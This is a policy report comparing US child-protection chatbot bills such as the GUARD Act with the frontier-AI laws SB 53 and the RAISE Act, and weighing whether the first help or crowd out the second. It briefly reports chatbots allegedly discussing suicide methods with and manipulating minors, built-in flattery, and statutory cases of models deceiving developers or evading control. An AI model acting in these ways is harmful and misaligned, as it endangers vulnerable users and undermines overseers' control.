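# Child-protection chatbot bills and the politics of frontier AI risk in the United States

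## The two kinds of bill and who supports them

Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States have worked on bills that address two separate dangers of artificial intelligence. Child-protection chatbot bills restrict, or set safety duties for, the AI chatbots that minors use. They mainly target AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Frontier bills place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These bills aim to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths or very large damage, for example from AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

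There are far more bills of the first kind. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the work of a technology policy think tank, put the number of state chatbot bills at nearly 100 in August 2026, with several more in Congress. On the frontier side, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted laws: California, New York and Illinois. (Bills and enacted laws are different units, so this is only a rough guide to the balance of activity.)

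Safety advocates, meaning people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, disagree about whether to back child-protection bills. Some think doing so will bring them allies and legal precedents for frontier oversight. Others think it will use up committee time, concessions and public attention that frontier bills need. Much of this depends on what the bills contain.

### How the child-protection wave began

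Two deaths did most to prompt the child-protection bills. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after spending hours every day with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In April 2025 Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and his parents say the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* recounts both cases. The difference between the two services matters for drafting a law, because Character.AI is a companion service, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people use for homework and office work.

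Both families sued, partly under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product or a failure to warn. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children.

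That same month, parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, said her son had been "manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots", according to K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators. The site also cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's technology. One in three of the teenagers surveyed had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

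The following month Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. Blumenthal credited the hearing in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He also said that he and Hawley began working on AI in 2023, well before either case was widely known, and described a joint framework for reviewing what AI can do. So the two senators came to chatbots from a broader interest in AI oversight.

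More cases have followed. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes the case of Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The article focuses on how the companies have responded in the states by seeking carve-outs, which exempt a class of products from a rule. Some carve-outs are uncontroversial, such as the exemptions for educational tools in Washington's and Oregon's 2026 companion laws.

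### What the GUARD Act would do

GUARD stands for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue. Hawley's bill has 19 co-sponsors. Including Hawley, its sponsors are 13 Democrats and 7 Republicans. On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's entire text and approved the new version unanimously. This report describes the version the committee reported to the full Senate on May 11, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026).

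Its central provision is a ban. A company that offers an AI companion to the public must keep out anyone whom its age check identifies as under 18. Parental consent makes no difference. (A rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would instead give parents of children under 13 "family accounts" from which to control the chatbot.)

To count as a companion, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in one of two ways. It can show persistent affection or attachment or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or it can keep up a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI easily fits this definition. ChatGPT is harder to place, since a general assistant that responds warmly to a teenager's troubles may or may not be simulating an emotional interaction. ITIF complains that many chatbot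 bills blur the two types and so regulate shopping and customer-service bots, which pose little risk of emotional dependence.

To enforce the ban, the bill requires everyone who uses a companion to hold an account and prove that they are an adult. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts when the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, and unfreeze each one only after an age check. They could accept a government ID, age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store that had already checked an ID, or any other commercially reasonable method, but not just a typed-in birth date. They would have to repeat the check periodically. The text does not require proof of age at every conversation, although The Record interpreted it that way. The original version required age checks for every chatbot, but this one requires them only for companions.

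The disclosure rules are broader, covering all chatbots and users of all ages. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system, not a human, and it may never claim otherwise. It may not present itself as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, and it must periodically remind users that it does not provide such services.

The bill would also create two federal crimes. The first is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide. Both apply to all chatbots, not just companions, so the second could cover a case like Raine's even if the ban did not apply to ChatGPT.

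Press reports disagree about the penalties because the committee changed them. The original bill set a maximum of $100,000, the figure The Record and K-12 Dive gave. The committee's version sets $250,000 for both the criminal fine per offense and the civil penalty per violation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, argued that the increase would push companies, especially small developers, to block young people altogether.

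Two less prominent clauses of the GUARD Act are relevant to the wider dispute. The first says that the bill does not preempt, or override, state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well. The second bars the US Attorney General, who may write regulations under the bill, from using them to address the development, deployment or general operation of AI systems beyond the bill's subject. The original version had no such limit. Congress would need to pass further legislation to extend the act into general AI oversight.

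### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its thresholds appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and most of the duties apply to large developers.

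The statute also gives catastrophic risk a number. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
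- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state does not set the safety standard, but a company can face a penalty for breaking its published framework.

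California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is the only kind of incident that counts without actual harm, and the deception must happen outside a test and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom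 vetoed.

SB 53 also protects a narrow group of whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for warning the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed the group. "Illusion" is a bit strong, since employees outside these safety roles can still use California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 gives them no new protection.

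The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it was once $10 million, and legislators also dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and took internal risk assessments out of public view.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act closely tracks the California law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same required contents for the published framework. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

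New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways and weaker in others. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, starting when they have good reason to believe one has happened. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. But the law has no whistleblower section, which legislators dropped along with third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the penalties, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In November 2026 the state's attorney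 general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### How the two kinds compare

| | GUARD Act (as reported) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Minors; all users, for disclosures | The general public | The general public |
| Companies covered | Anyone offering a chatbot to consumers, whatever their size | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
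| What triggers the duty | Offering a chatbot or companion to the public | Being a large developer, releasing a model, or discovering an incident | As in SB 53, plus registration |
| Who enforces it | US Attorney General; state attorneys general, for injunctions only | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General; state office for registration |
| Maximum penalty | $250,000 per violation or offense | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

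The two kinds of law hardly overlap in the harms they address. The deaths of Setzer and Raine would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, whose casualty threshold is more than 50 in one incident. A model that helped an adult build a biological weapon would not violate the GUARD Act. Some companies fall under both kinds of law, such as OpenAI, which trains frontier models and offers a chatbot to the public. A small companion app that runs on another company's model would fall under only the GUARD Act. The committee reduced the overlap in companies when it rewrote that bill's crimes, which originally covered anyone who designed or developed an offending chatbot and now cover only whoever makes it publicly available.

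The two kinds of bill also work differently. The GUARD Act bans a product for a class of customers and specifies what chatbots must disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to write down how they handle risk, publish it and follow it. None of the three imposes a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Both states' legislatures wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put this in the findings, which are not binding. Duty-of-care language is more common in bills about children online, where ITIF objects to it as vague and likely to lead to lawsuits.

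Comparing only the maximum penalties per violation is misleading, because the number of violations could differ greatly. A frontier developer publishes a handful of documents a year, so $1 million per violation adds up slowly. A popular companion app might let in thousands of minors, and if a court counted each as a separate violation, a thousand of them would expose the company to up to $250 million under the GUARD Act.

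Government officials do nearly all the enforcing. The RAISE Act expressly bars injured people from suing under the statute themselves (a "private right of action"), and the GUARD Act does not create a right to do so. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

The bills also fared very differently in negotiation. The maximum penalties in both frontier laws fell by nine-tenths before the final versions. The GUARD Act's went up two and a half times, though the committee paired the increase with narrower definitions and fewer age checks. This difference may matter to anyone considering an alliance with child-safety groups, but three bills are too few to prove much, and the GUARD Act has not yet faced the kind of late bargaining that the two state laws went through.

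### The groups involved

Common Sense Media is on the child-safety side. Encode, which began as a youth movement called Encode Justice, works on both child safety and frontier AI. It has campaigned against harmful AI companions and was one of three official sponsors of SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for AI safeguards ranging from children's safety to frontier oversight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems.

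The companies do not form a single bloc. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53 while industry associations opposed it.

### What could be crowded out

Crowding out happens when one measure displaces another that needs the same limited resources. Child-protection and frontier AI bills could compete for four such resources.

The first is legislative time. Committees have limited time for markups and chambers for debate, and in Congress any bill that has not passed dies when the two-year term ends.

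Companies and their allies in a legislature will also make concessions in bargaining and expect something in return. If they accept rules for children's chatbots, they might ask for a weaker frontier bill or for federal preemption of the state laws described above.

Advocacy groups also have limited money and staff, so a lobbyist who spends the spring on age verification has less time for incident reporting. This tradeoff affects groups that would otherwise work on frontier bills, such as Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation, but hardly affects Common Sense Media.

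The last is public attention, whose supply is the least obviously fixed. A grieving parent's testimony is far easier to grasp than a risk assessment for a model nobody outside the company has used. Such testimony might lead voters to think chatbots are the only problem with AI, or it might get them interested in AI regulation for the first time.

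## The case that child-protection bills open the way to frontier oversight

People who think child-protection bills help frontier oversight give four reasons. The bills make AI safety a live political issue, could create audits and other tools that also suit frontier models, could establish that AI developers owe duties to the public, and get child-safety groups working with AI safety advocates. *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, a November 2025 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, presents much of this case. Each reason could be right or wrong independently of the others, so each needs a separate test.

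### Getting safety onto the agenda

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, told Transformer that the focus on children "has caused safety to become a conversation in AI". Before that, in his view, the conversation was about how to win the race against China.

Weiss had reason to see it that way in 2025. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, by the law professor Peter Salib (2025), describes how little interest the new administration had in AI safety. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI soon after taking office. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told an international summit that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

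The children's cases arguably gave politicians of both parties a reason to discuss AI safety at a time when the White House discouraged it, but to say they caused the interest in frontier oversight would be an overstatement. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had made catastrophic risk a public subject in 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. Supporters of child-protection bills were already making broader arguments about AI safety before most of the bills existed. In a February 2025 press release from the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025), one supporter rejected the idea that the AI race is a choice between being first and being safe.

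The theory behind the agenda argument comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described policymaking as three streams: the problems people worry about, the policies specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as a change of administration. The streams usually run separately, and a policy window is the short period when they meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a window requires high attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to choose it. Most windows close unused because attention shifts to another problem. Policymakers seldom have time to design a solution while a window is open, so it helps to have one ready.

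On this account, the deaths of Setzer and Raine created a political opportunity for bills on children and chatbots. Safety advocates already have draft laws on frontier models, and they hope that the same opportunity, or a related one, will be enough to pass those too.

Attention is easy to measure but does not always lead to laws. In *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, Ring-Ramirez and Earl cite a 2009 study by Olzak and Soule, which found that environmental protests produced more congressional hearings but not more laws. The agenda argument would fail even before the lawmaking stage if coverage and hearings on children's chatbots increased but attention to catastrophic risk did not.

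A rise in attention to frontier risk would not prove that child-protection bills open the way to frontier oversight either, because an event like the 2026 hack involving OpenAI could cause that rise without child-safety campaigners. A legislator who started working on AI because of the children's cases and then took up catastrophic risk would be better evidence. Hawley and Blumenthal are not examples, because they were already working on AI oversight in general in 2023.

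### Tests, audits and safety by design

The second argument depends on what the bills contain. If a law makes developers test a model before release, open it to outside auditors and publish the findings, regulators could use the same procedures to look for dangers to everyone. Weiss compares AI products to children's car seats, which must be tested and which parents should not use if they fail. He thinks that asking what harm a product can do, and trying to provoke that harm before release, would benefit adults as well as children. Transformer gives weapons development and loss of human control as examples of the wider risks.

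The most ambitious attempt at this was the original version of California's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. It would have created a nine-member standards board, with the governor, the Senate and the Assembly each appointing three members, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The board would have had until January 1, 2028 to adopt criteria for estimating a product's risk to children, according to the bill's official digest.

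Developers would then have had to assess their own products. An early draft from the California Legislature (2025) defined this assessment as a structured evaluation of "known or reasonably foreseeable risks to children". Each product would have carried a label stating its purpose, workings, data sources and risk level. The bill also provided for audits before and after release and for disclosure of incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064) was passed* (2025) also lists a duty to register products, fines of up to $25,000 per violation, and a right for parents and children to sue for damages.

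The original AB 1064 went further on outside audits than the frontier laws in California and New York. SB 53 only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, and New York's legislators dropped third-party audits from the RAISE Act. The original AB 1064 covered a broad range of AI systems that affect children, so it might well have required an outside audit of a general assistant like ChatGPT.

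The scheme's backers soon cut it over budget concerns but kept the limits on companion chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), which analyzes the May 23 version, describes a bill that mainly prohibits certain products for children and the use of children's personal information in training. Weiss prefers the original, but Governor Newsom vetoed even the weaker bill. Common Sense Media later joined OpenAI in proposing a California measure that revived part of the idea. It included annual risk assessments and independent child-safety audits, which auditors would report to the state attorney general.

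Two things could carry over from child protection to catastrophic risk: the legal right to inspect a model before release, and a profession of auditors with experience of doing it. The audit findings themselves would be less useful, because an auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages a lonely 13-year-old to depend on it learns nothing about whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

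The technical overlap is also smaller than the car-seat comparison suggests. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, write from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that existing AI safety research makes assumptions that do not fit the legal and ethical limits on work against child sexual abuse. For example, a tester who asks a model for sexual images of children, to see whether it complies, may be committing a crime. (Tests for emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm do not have this problem.)

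Product testing works best when everyone knows how a product can fail. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* gives the example of hairdryers, which electrocuted an average of 13 people a year before the testing company UL introduced tougher standards in the early 1990s. Afterward there was one such death in seven years. People knew how hairdryers killed, and a laboratory could test for it, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will evade its developer's control.

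Sonia Livingstone, a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety, gives a more general reason to expect overlap. She favors regulating how companies build products, an approach she calls safety by design, over regulating particular harms, because it better covers risks that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a duty to look for risks during development would apply to new harmful features that a ban on romantic chatbots for minors would not cover.

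Livingstone also told Transformer that adults are as vulnerable as children to manipulation and persuasion, including the flattery built into leading chatbots, so designing it out would benefit everybody. She thinks there is "something mad" about the alternative of asking teachers to teach children not to trust systems they will probably use for decades.

By Livingstone's distinction, the original AB 1064 and SB 53 are both process laws. The GUARD Act mostly sets rules against particular harms and requires no audits or pre-release testing of models. This is a problem for the shared-tools argument, because the GUARD Act won a unanimous vote in a Senate committee but contains few tools that frontier oversight could use. Transformer concedes that banning emotionally engaging chatbots for children would do little about wider problems, and both Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, and the former OpenAI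 policy researcher Miles Brundage object to treating child safety in isolation.

Weiss himself calls age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids", but it is hard to see how age checks could reduce catastrophic risk. If the child-protection laws that pass consist mostly of such measures, the shared-tools argument is wrong in practice, even if it is sensible in principle. It would also be wrong if a state set up audits but the auditors never gained the power to examine risks other than those to children.

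### Setting a precedent

Some critics of AI regulation say that the developer of a general-purpose tool should not have to answer for what people do with it. A law that makes developers responsible for foreseeable harm to children contradicts that position. A legislator who proposes a frontier bill can then argue for adding to the list of harms, which should be easier than establishing the duty. The wording already overlaps a little, since AB 1064's assessments concerned "reasonably foreseeable" risks and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material.

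A statute can serve as a precedent by giving later legislators a talking point and a text to copy, but it does not bind them the way a higher court's ruling binds a lower court. Salib suggested in June 2025 that states could more easily copy a well-drafted frontier law than write incompatible ones, and New York later rewrote its act to follow California's. But New York was copying another frontier law, which is not much evidence that legislators will extend a rule about children's chatbots to biological weapons.

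New York's experience also shows that a bill can lose a duty during negotiations. The version of the RAISE Act that Salib defended required developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. The amended act imposes no general duty of care. The GUARD Act doesn't impose one either, and its limit on the Attorney General's regulations makes it even harder to use as a basis for frontier oversight.

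If the precedent argument is right, sponsors of frontier bills should cite child-protection laws in debate or borrow their definitions and enforcement provisions. If they do not, that would be evidence against the argument. Stronger evidence would be legislators who had voted for duties toward children opposing a frontier bill by arguing that children are a special case, because their earlier vote would then have given them a principled reason to oppose the bill.

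### Building relationships

Work on a child-protection bill could build relationships that help a later frontier bill, even if the texts of the two bills do not overlap. Lobbyists and legislative staff who have negotiated one bill together know whom to call about the next. Parents who have testified about a chatbot know which senators listened, and a safety advocate who helped them prepare may later ask them for support.

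Some of these connections exist, for example within Encode, which works on both subjects. Bruce Reed, head of AI at Common Sense Media, a leading child-safety group, led work on President Biden's executive order on AI and secured voluntary commitments from frontier developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed joined the group in March 2025 but had also advised it from 2015 to 2020, so the recent bills did not create this connection.

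Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, said in 2025 that a bipartisan coalition was "coalescing" around the need to restrain Big Tech and make AI benefit children and communities. Point of View, a Christian talk-radio program, republished the remarks on its website. A group known for warning about superhuman AI might otherwise struggle to reach religious conservatives.

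Relationships between AI safety groups and parent groups do little for frontier oversight if the safety groups lobby for children's bills but the parent groups stay silent on frontier bills. Joint letters about children would not show that parent groups would support a frontier bill. Testimony for such a bill from a parent group that had never before taken a position on catastrophic risk would be good evidence. So would a child-safety group rejecting a deal that offered chatbot rules in exchange for weaker frontier rules, since the group would be giving up rules it wanted.

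### Whether Kingdon's conditions for spillover hold

Kingdon used the term "spillover" for cases where success on one subject makes success on a similar subject more likely. One of his examples was transportation, where Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and then trucking and railroads in 1980. He gave three reasons for spillover: politicians want to repeat a formula that worked, the winning coalition can move on to the next subject, and advocates can argue from the earlier success. Zahariadis, in a passage Hudson quotes in *spill over*, emphasizes the coalition. In his account, spillover occurs when policy entrepreneurs, the people who invest their own effort in promoting a proposal, transfer a winning coalition from one issue to another.

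Spillover first requires a child-protection bill to succeed. States have enacted such bills, including the 2026 companion-chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon, so spillover could begin there. In Congress, the GUARD Act has won a committee vote but has not become law.

The subjects must also be similar, and these are only partly so. Airlines and trucking were both regulated through control of prices and market entry, and the same remedy worked for both. Children's chatbots and frontier models share a technology and some companies, but the harms and most of the remedies differ. The political appeal does not transfer easily either. A frontier bill mostly offers to prevent something that has not happened, while child-protection bills offer a legislator identifiable victims, parents who can testify and a cause that, according to Transformer, 90% of the US public wants Congress to put ahead of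 growth in the tech sector.

Legislators do not need a strict logical connection between two issues to move from one to the other. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, argues that spillover depends partly on which issues policymakers associate with each other and on whether the knowledge and resources for the second issue are already in place. A legislator who has learned enough to write a law on air pollution can help with one on water pollution. Similarly, a Senate aide who has spent a year on chatbots can start work on frontier AI already knowing how companies train models and which of their lawyers to expect.

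DeGolia also shows how hard it is to predict where spillover will occur. He discusses a table that compares the problems Gallup respondents named as most important with the subjects of congressional hearings. Public concern about energy correlated with hearings on the economy (0.49) but not significantly with hearings on the environment, which people commonly associate with energy. DeGolia does not claim that these correlations show cause and effect. Congress may therefore not group chatbots and frontier models together as "AI", even though outsiders do.

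Kingdon's theory can also support the opposing case, because policy windows close when participants feel they have dealt with the problem, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book. Whether a child-protection law would have that effect depends on what legislators think the problem is. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Legislators who think the problem is that chatbots harm children could see the GUARD Act as a solution. But if the problem is that companies release AI systems without knowing what they will do, the act deals with only one instance of it. Safety advocates who back the bill therefore have an interest in describing it as a first step, while a sponsor who wants credit for solving the problem has an interest in describing it as the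 answer.

### Accepting the limited bill on offer

Salib's article defends a similar kind of patience, and supporters of child-protection bills could borrow its argument. He addressed writers who agreed that AI could cause disasters but opposed the bills meant to prevent them, first SB 1047 and then the RAISE Act. They complained of vague terms, weak enforcement and burdens on small companies. Salib answered that such objections apply to nearly any law, and that rejecting an imperfect bill makes sense only if you can describe a better one and have reason to expect a legislature to offer it. In 2025 he advised people worried about catastrophic risk to "take the W", because he saw no prospect of a federal AI safety law.

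Salib, however, defended frontier bills and does not argue for child-protection bills. He is skeptical of AI regulation in general. He considers the average AI bill "horrible" and praises the RAISE Act partly because it was narrow, let companies choose their own safeguards and barred private lawsuits. A reader could accept all of this and consistently oppose the GUARD Act.

His reasoning can still apply to a child-protection bill, but it needs an extra step. The RAISE Act addressed catastrophic risk directly. For someone mainly concerned with that risk, most of the value of a child-protection bill lies in a frontier law that might follow, and Salib warned against waiting for such a law. He also thought time was short, calling four years "an eternity in the world of AI". The original AB 1064 gave its board until 2028 just to write the criteria for rating products.

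So Salib's argument favors a child-protection bill most clearly where no frontier bill has a chance of passing, as he believed was the case in Congress in 2025. If a legislature is considering both kinds of bill, he would advise putting the effort into the frontier bill.

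## The case that child-protection bills use up the opportunity

Several critics think that passing a narrow child-protection bill can make a better one less likely, because legislators then feel they have dealt with the problem and move on. If so, accepting the narrow bill is a mistake. The critics disagree with the bills' supporters about what lawmakers should do while the public is paying attention, not about whether to protect children.

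### Leicht's argument against narrow fixes

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes the case at greatest length in *AI & Child Safety*, an essay that followed the Raine family's lawsuit over ChatGPT. It starts from the idea of a political "flashpoint", when AI affects something people already care about and gives an abstract debate an example of visible harm. Few harms are as visible as a child's death, and a company cannot easily blame the user for it. Leicht points to social media, where hearings and bills often followed a story about harm to children. He also thinks the timing is unusually good, because neither party has settled its position on AI.

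Leicht thinks companies want that pressure to go away and expect fixes aimed only at children to achieve this. After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced plans to detect users' ages and adjust content accordingly, and it introduced parental controls in the meantime. Leicht strongly suspected that the company was lobbying for similar laws, but gave no evidence. Futurism later reported that organizers at several child-safety nonprofits had discovered that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which had looked like a grassroots group.

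Leicht then argues that such fixes work badly. Children lie about their age, switch accounts or pester their parents for an adult one. Blocking mainstream services can also send users to worse ones, as he says happened when states such as Louisiana restricted pornography. Downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, shot up when Britain introduced its Online Safety Act, and he attributes much of the surge to minors. He sees problems with special children's versions too. He says YouTube Kids often offers unsettling videos, and that parents supervise it less closely because of the label. Checks strict enough to prevent all this would intrude on everyone's privacy.

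He concludes that age limits "really work nowhere", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. A surge in VPN downloads shows that some people got around the checks, but not how many children the checks kept out.

A law requiring age checks can help a company even if it protects few children. When a child is later harmed, the developer can say that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got around it. The GUARD Act is partly open to this objection, because a teenager could borrow a parent's verified account and the company could point to its age check. This defense is weaker against the two crimes the bill creates, because they concern what a chatbot does with minors rather than who passed the age check.

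The last step of Leicht's argument matters most for frontier oversight. He sees the teenagers' deaths as especially visible cases of the general problem of how very persuasive AI systems should treat people who may not be able to resist them. The problem affects adults too, and he expects it to grow as the systems draw on more of their users' lives. In what Leicht calls "whack-a-mole", each narrow fix removes some of the cases that made people notice the problem but leaves the underlying systems unchanged.

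Some experimental evidence supports the idea that modest fixes reduce demand for stricter ones. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials on voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek tough regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This finding applies better to OpenAI's parental controls than to the GUARD Act, because the experiments tested voluntary measures, not laws.

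Leicht wants safety advocates to use the opportunity to push for a broader law, and would be happy for child safety to start that debate. He admits he does not quite know what the law should contain, but names two mistakes to avoid. One is to write the law around today's chatbots, for example by assuming that people will always use them through an app and in text. The other is to rely on shallow tests that a company can train its model to pass.

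Leicht tentatively prefers private governance. Legislators would set the safety goals, and they and government agencies would license private regulatory organizations to work out how developers should meet those goals. He hopes that organizations competing in a market would have an incentive to find good tests, and he likes that legislators would not have to settle the technical details in advance. (The organizations might also compete by going easy on developers, so a lot would depend on the licensing.) But he recommends the scheme "at least" for near-term harms and does not make the same claim for long-term risks, so a legislature that took his advice might still need a separate law on catastrophic risk.

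### Brundage's worry about a patchwork

Miles Brundage is also glad that policymakers take child safety seriously, but he told Transformer that he worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Such laws could impose conflicting requirements on companies and still leave some risks unaddressed. This would be a problem even if legislatures had unlimited time and child-protection bills crowded out nothing else.

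Ideally, Brundage would have federal rules require frontier companies to disclose how effective their safety and security practices are and have those practices audited. The rules would cover risks to children, among other subjects. They would require more than California's frontier law, SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

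Weiss would reverse Brundage's order and start with audits to protect children. Brundage's order produces tidier law, but it gives up the main political advantage of the children's bills, which is that a legislator can explain them in one sentence.

People concerned mainly with children can also object to a patchwork of state laws. A report covered in StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* argued that inconsistent state definitions make compliance harder and divert attention from safeguards against documented risks to children. If that is right, the bills can displace better child protection as well as frontier oversight.

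### A campaigner's case against weak bills

Some child-safety campaigners would rather have no law than a weak one. In Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, a campaigner describes testifying at the Colorado Capitol against HB 26-1263, a chatbot bill the campaigner blames on industry lobbyists. Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, a Colorado girl who died by suicide at 13, also testified. At an earlier hearing, Montoya had told legislators, "No bill is better than this bill", according to Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*.

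The campaigner objected to phrases such as "technically feasible" and "reasonable measures", which would let a company decide for itself whether it had to remove a dangerous feature. A chatbot would have to show a suicidal child a crisis-line number, but could then resume the conversation that had made the child dependent on it. The campaigner also feared that the new law would lead courts to throw out families' lawsuits.

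Legislators answered that they had to pass something now and could strengthen it later. In the campaigner's experience, they don't strengthen it, and in the next session the same people say "we can't pass another one for at least a few more years". This is one person's report, and a legislator might say this just to end a meeting. But the campaigner had spoken with dozens of lawmakers in six months and had no reason to discourage child-protection bills in general, and praises the GUARD Act as a model in the same account.

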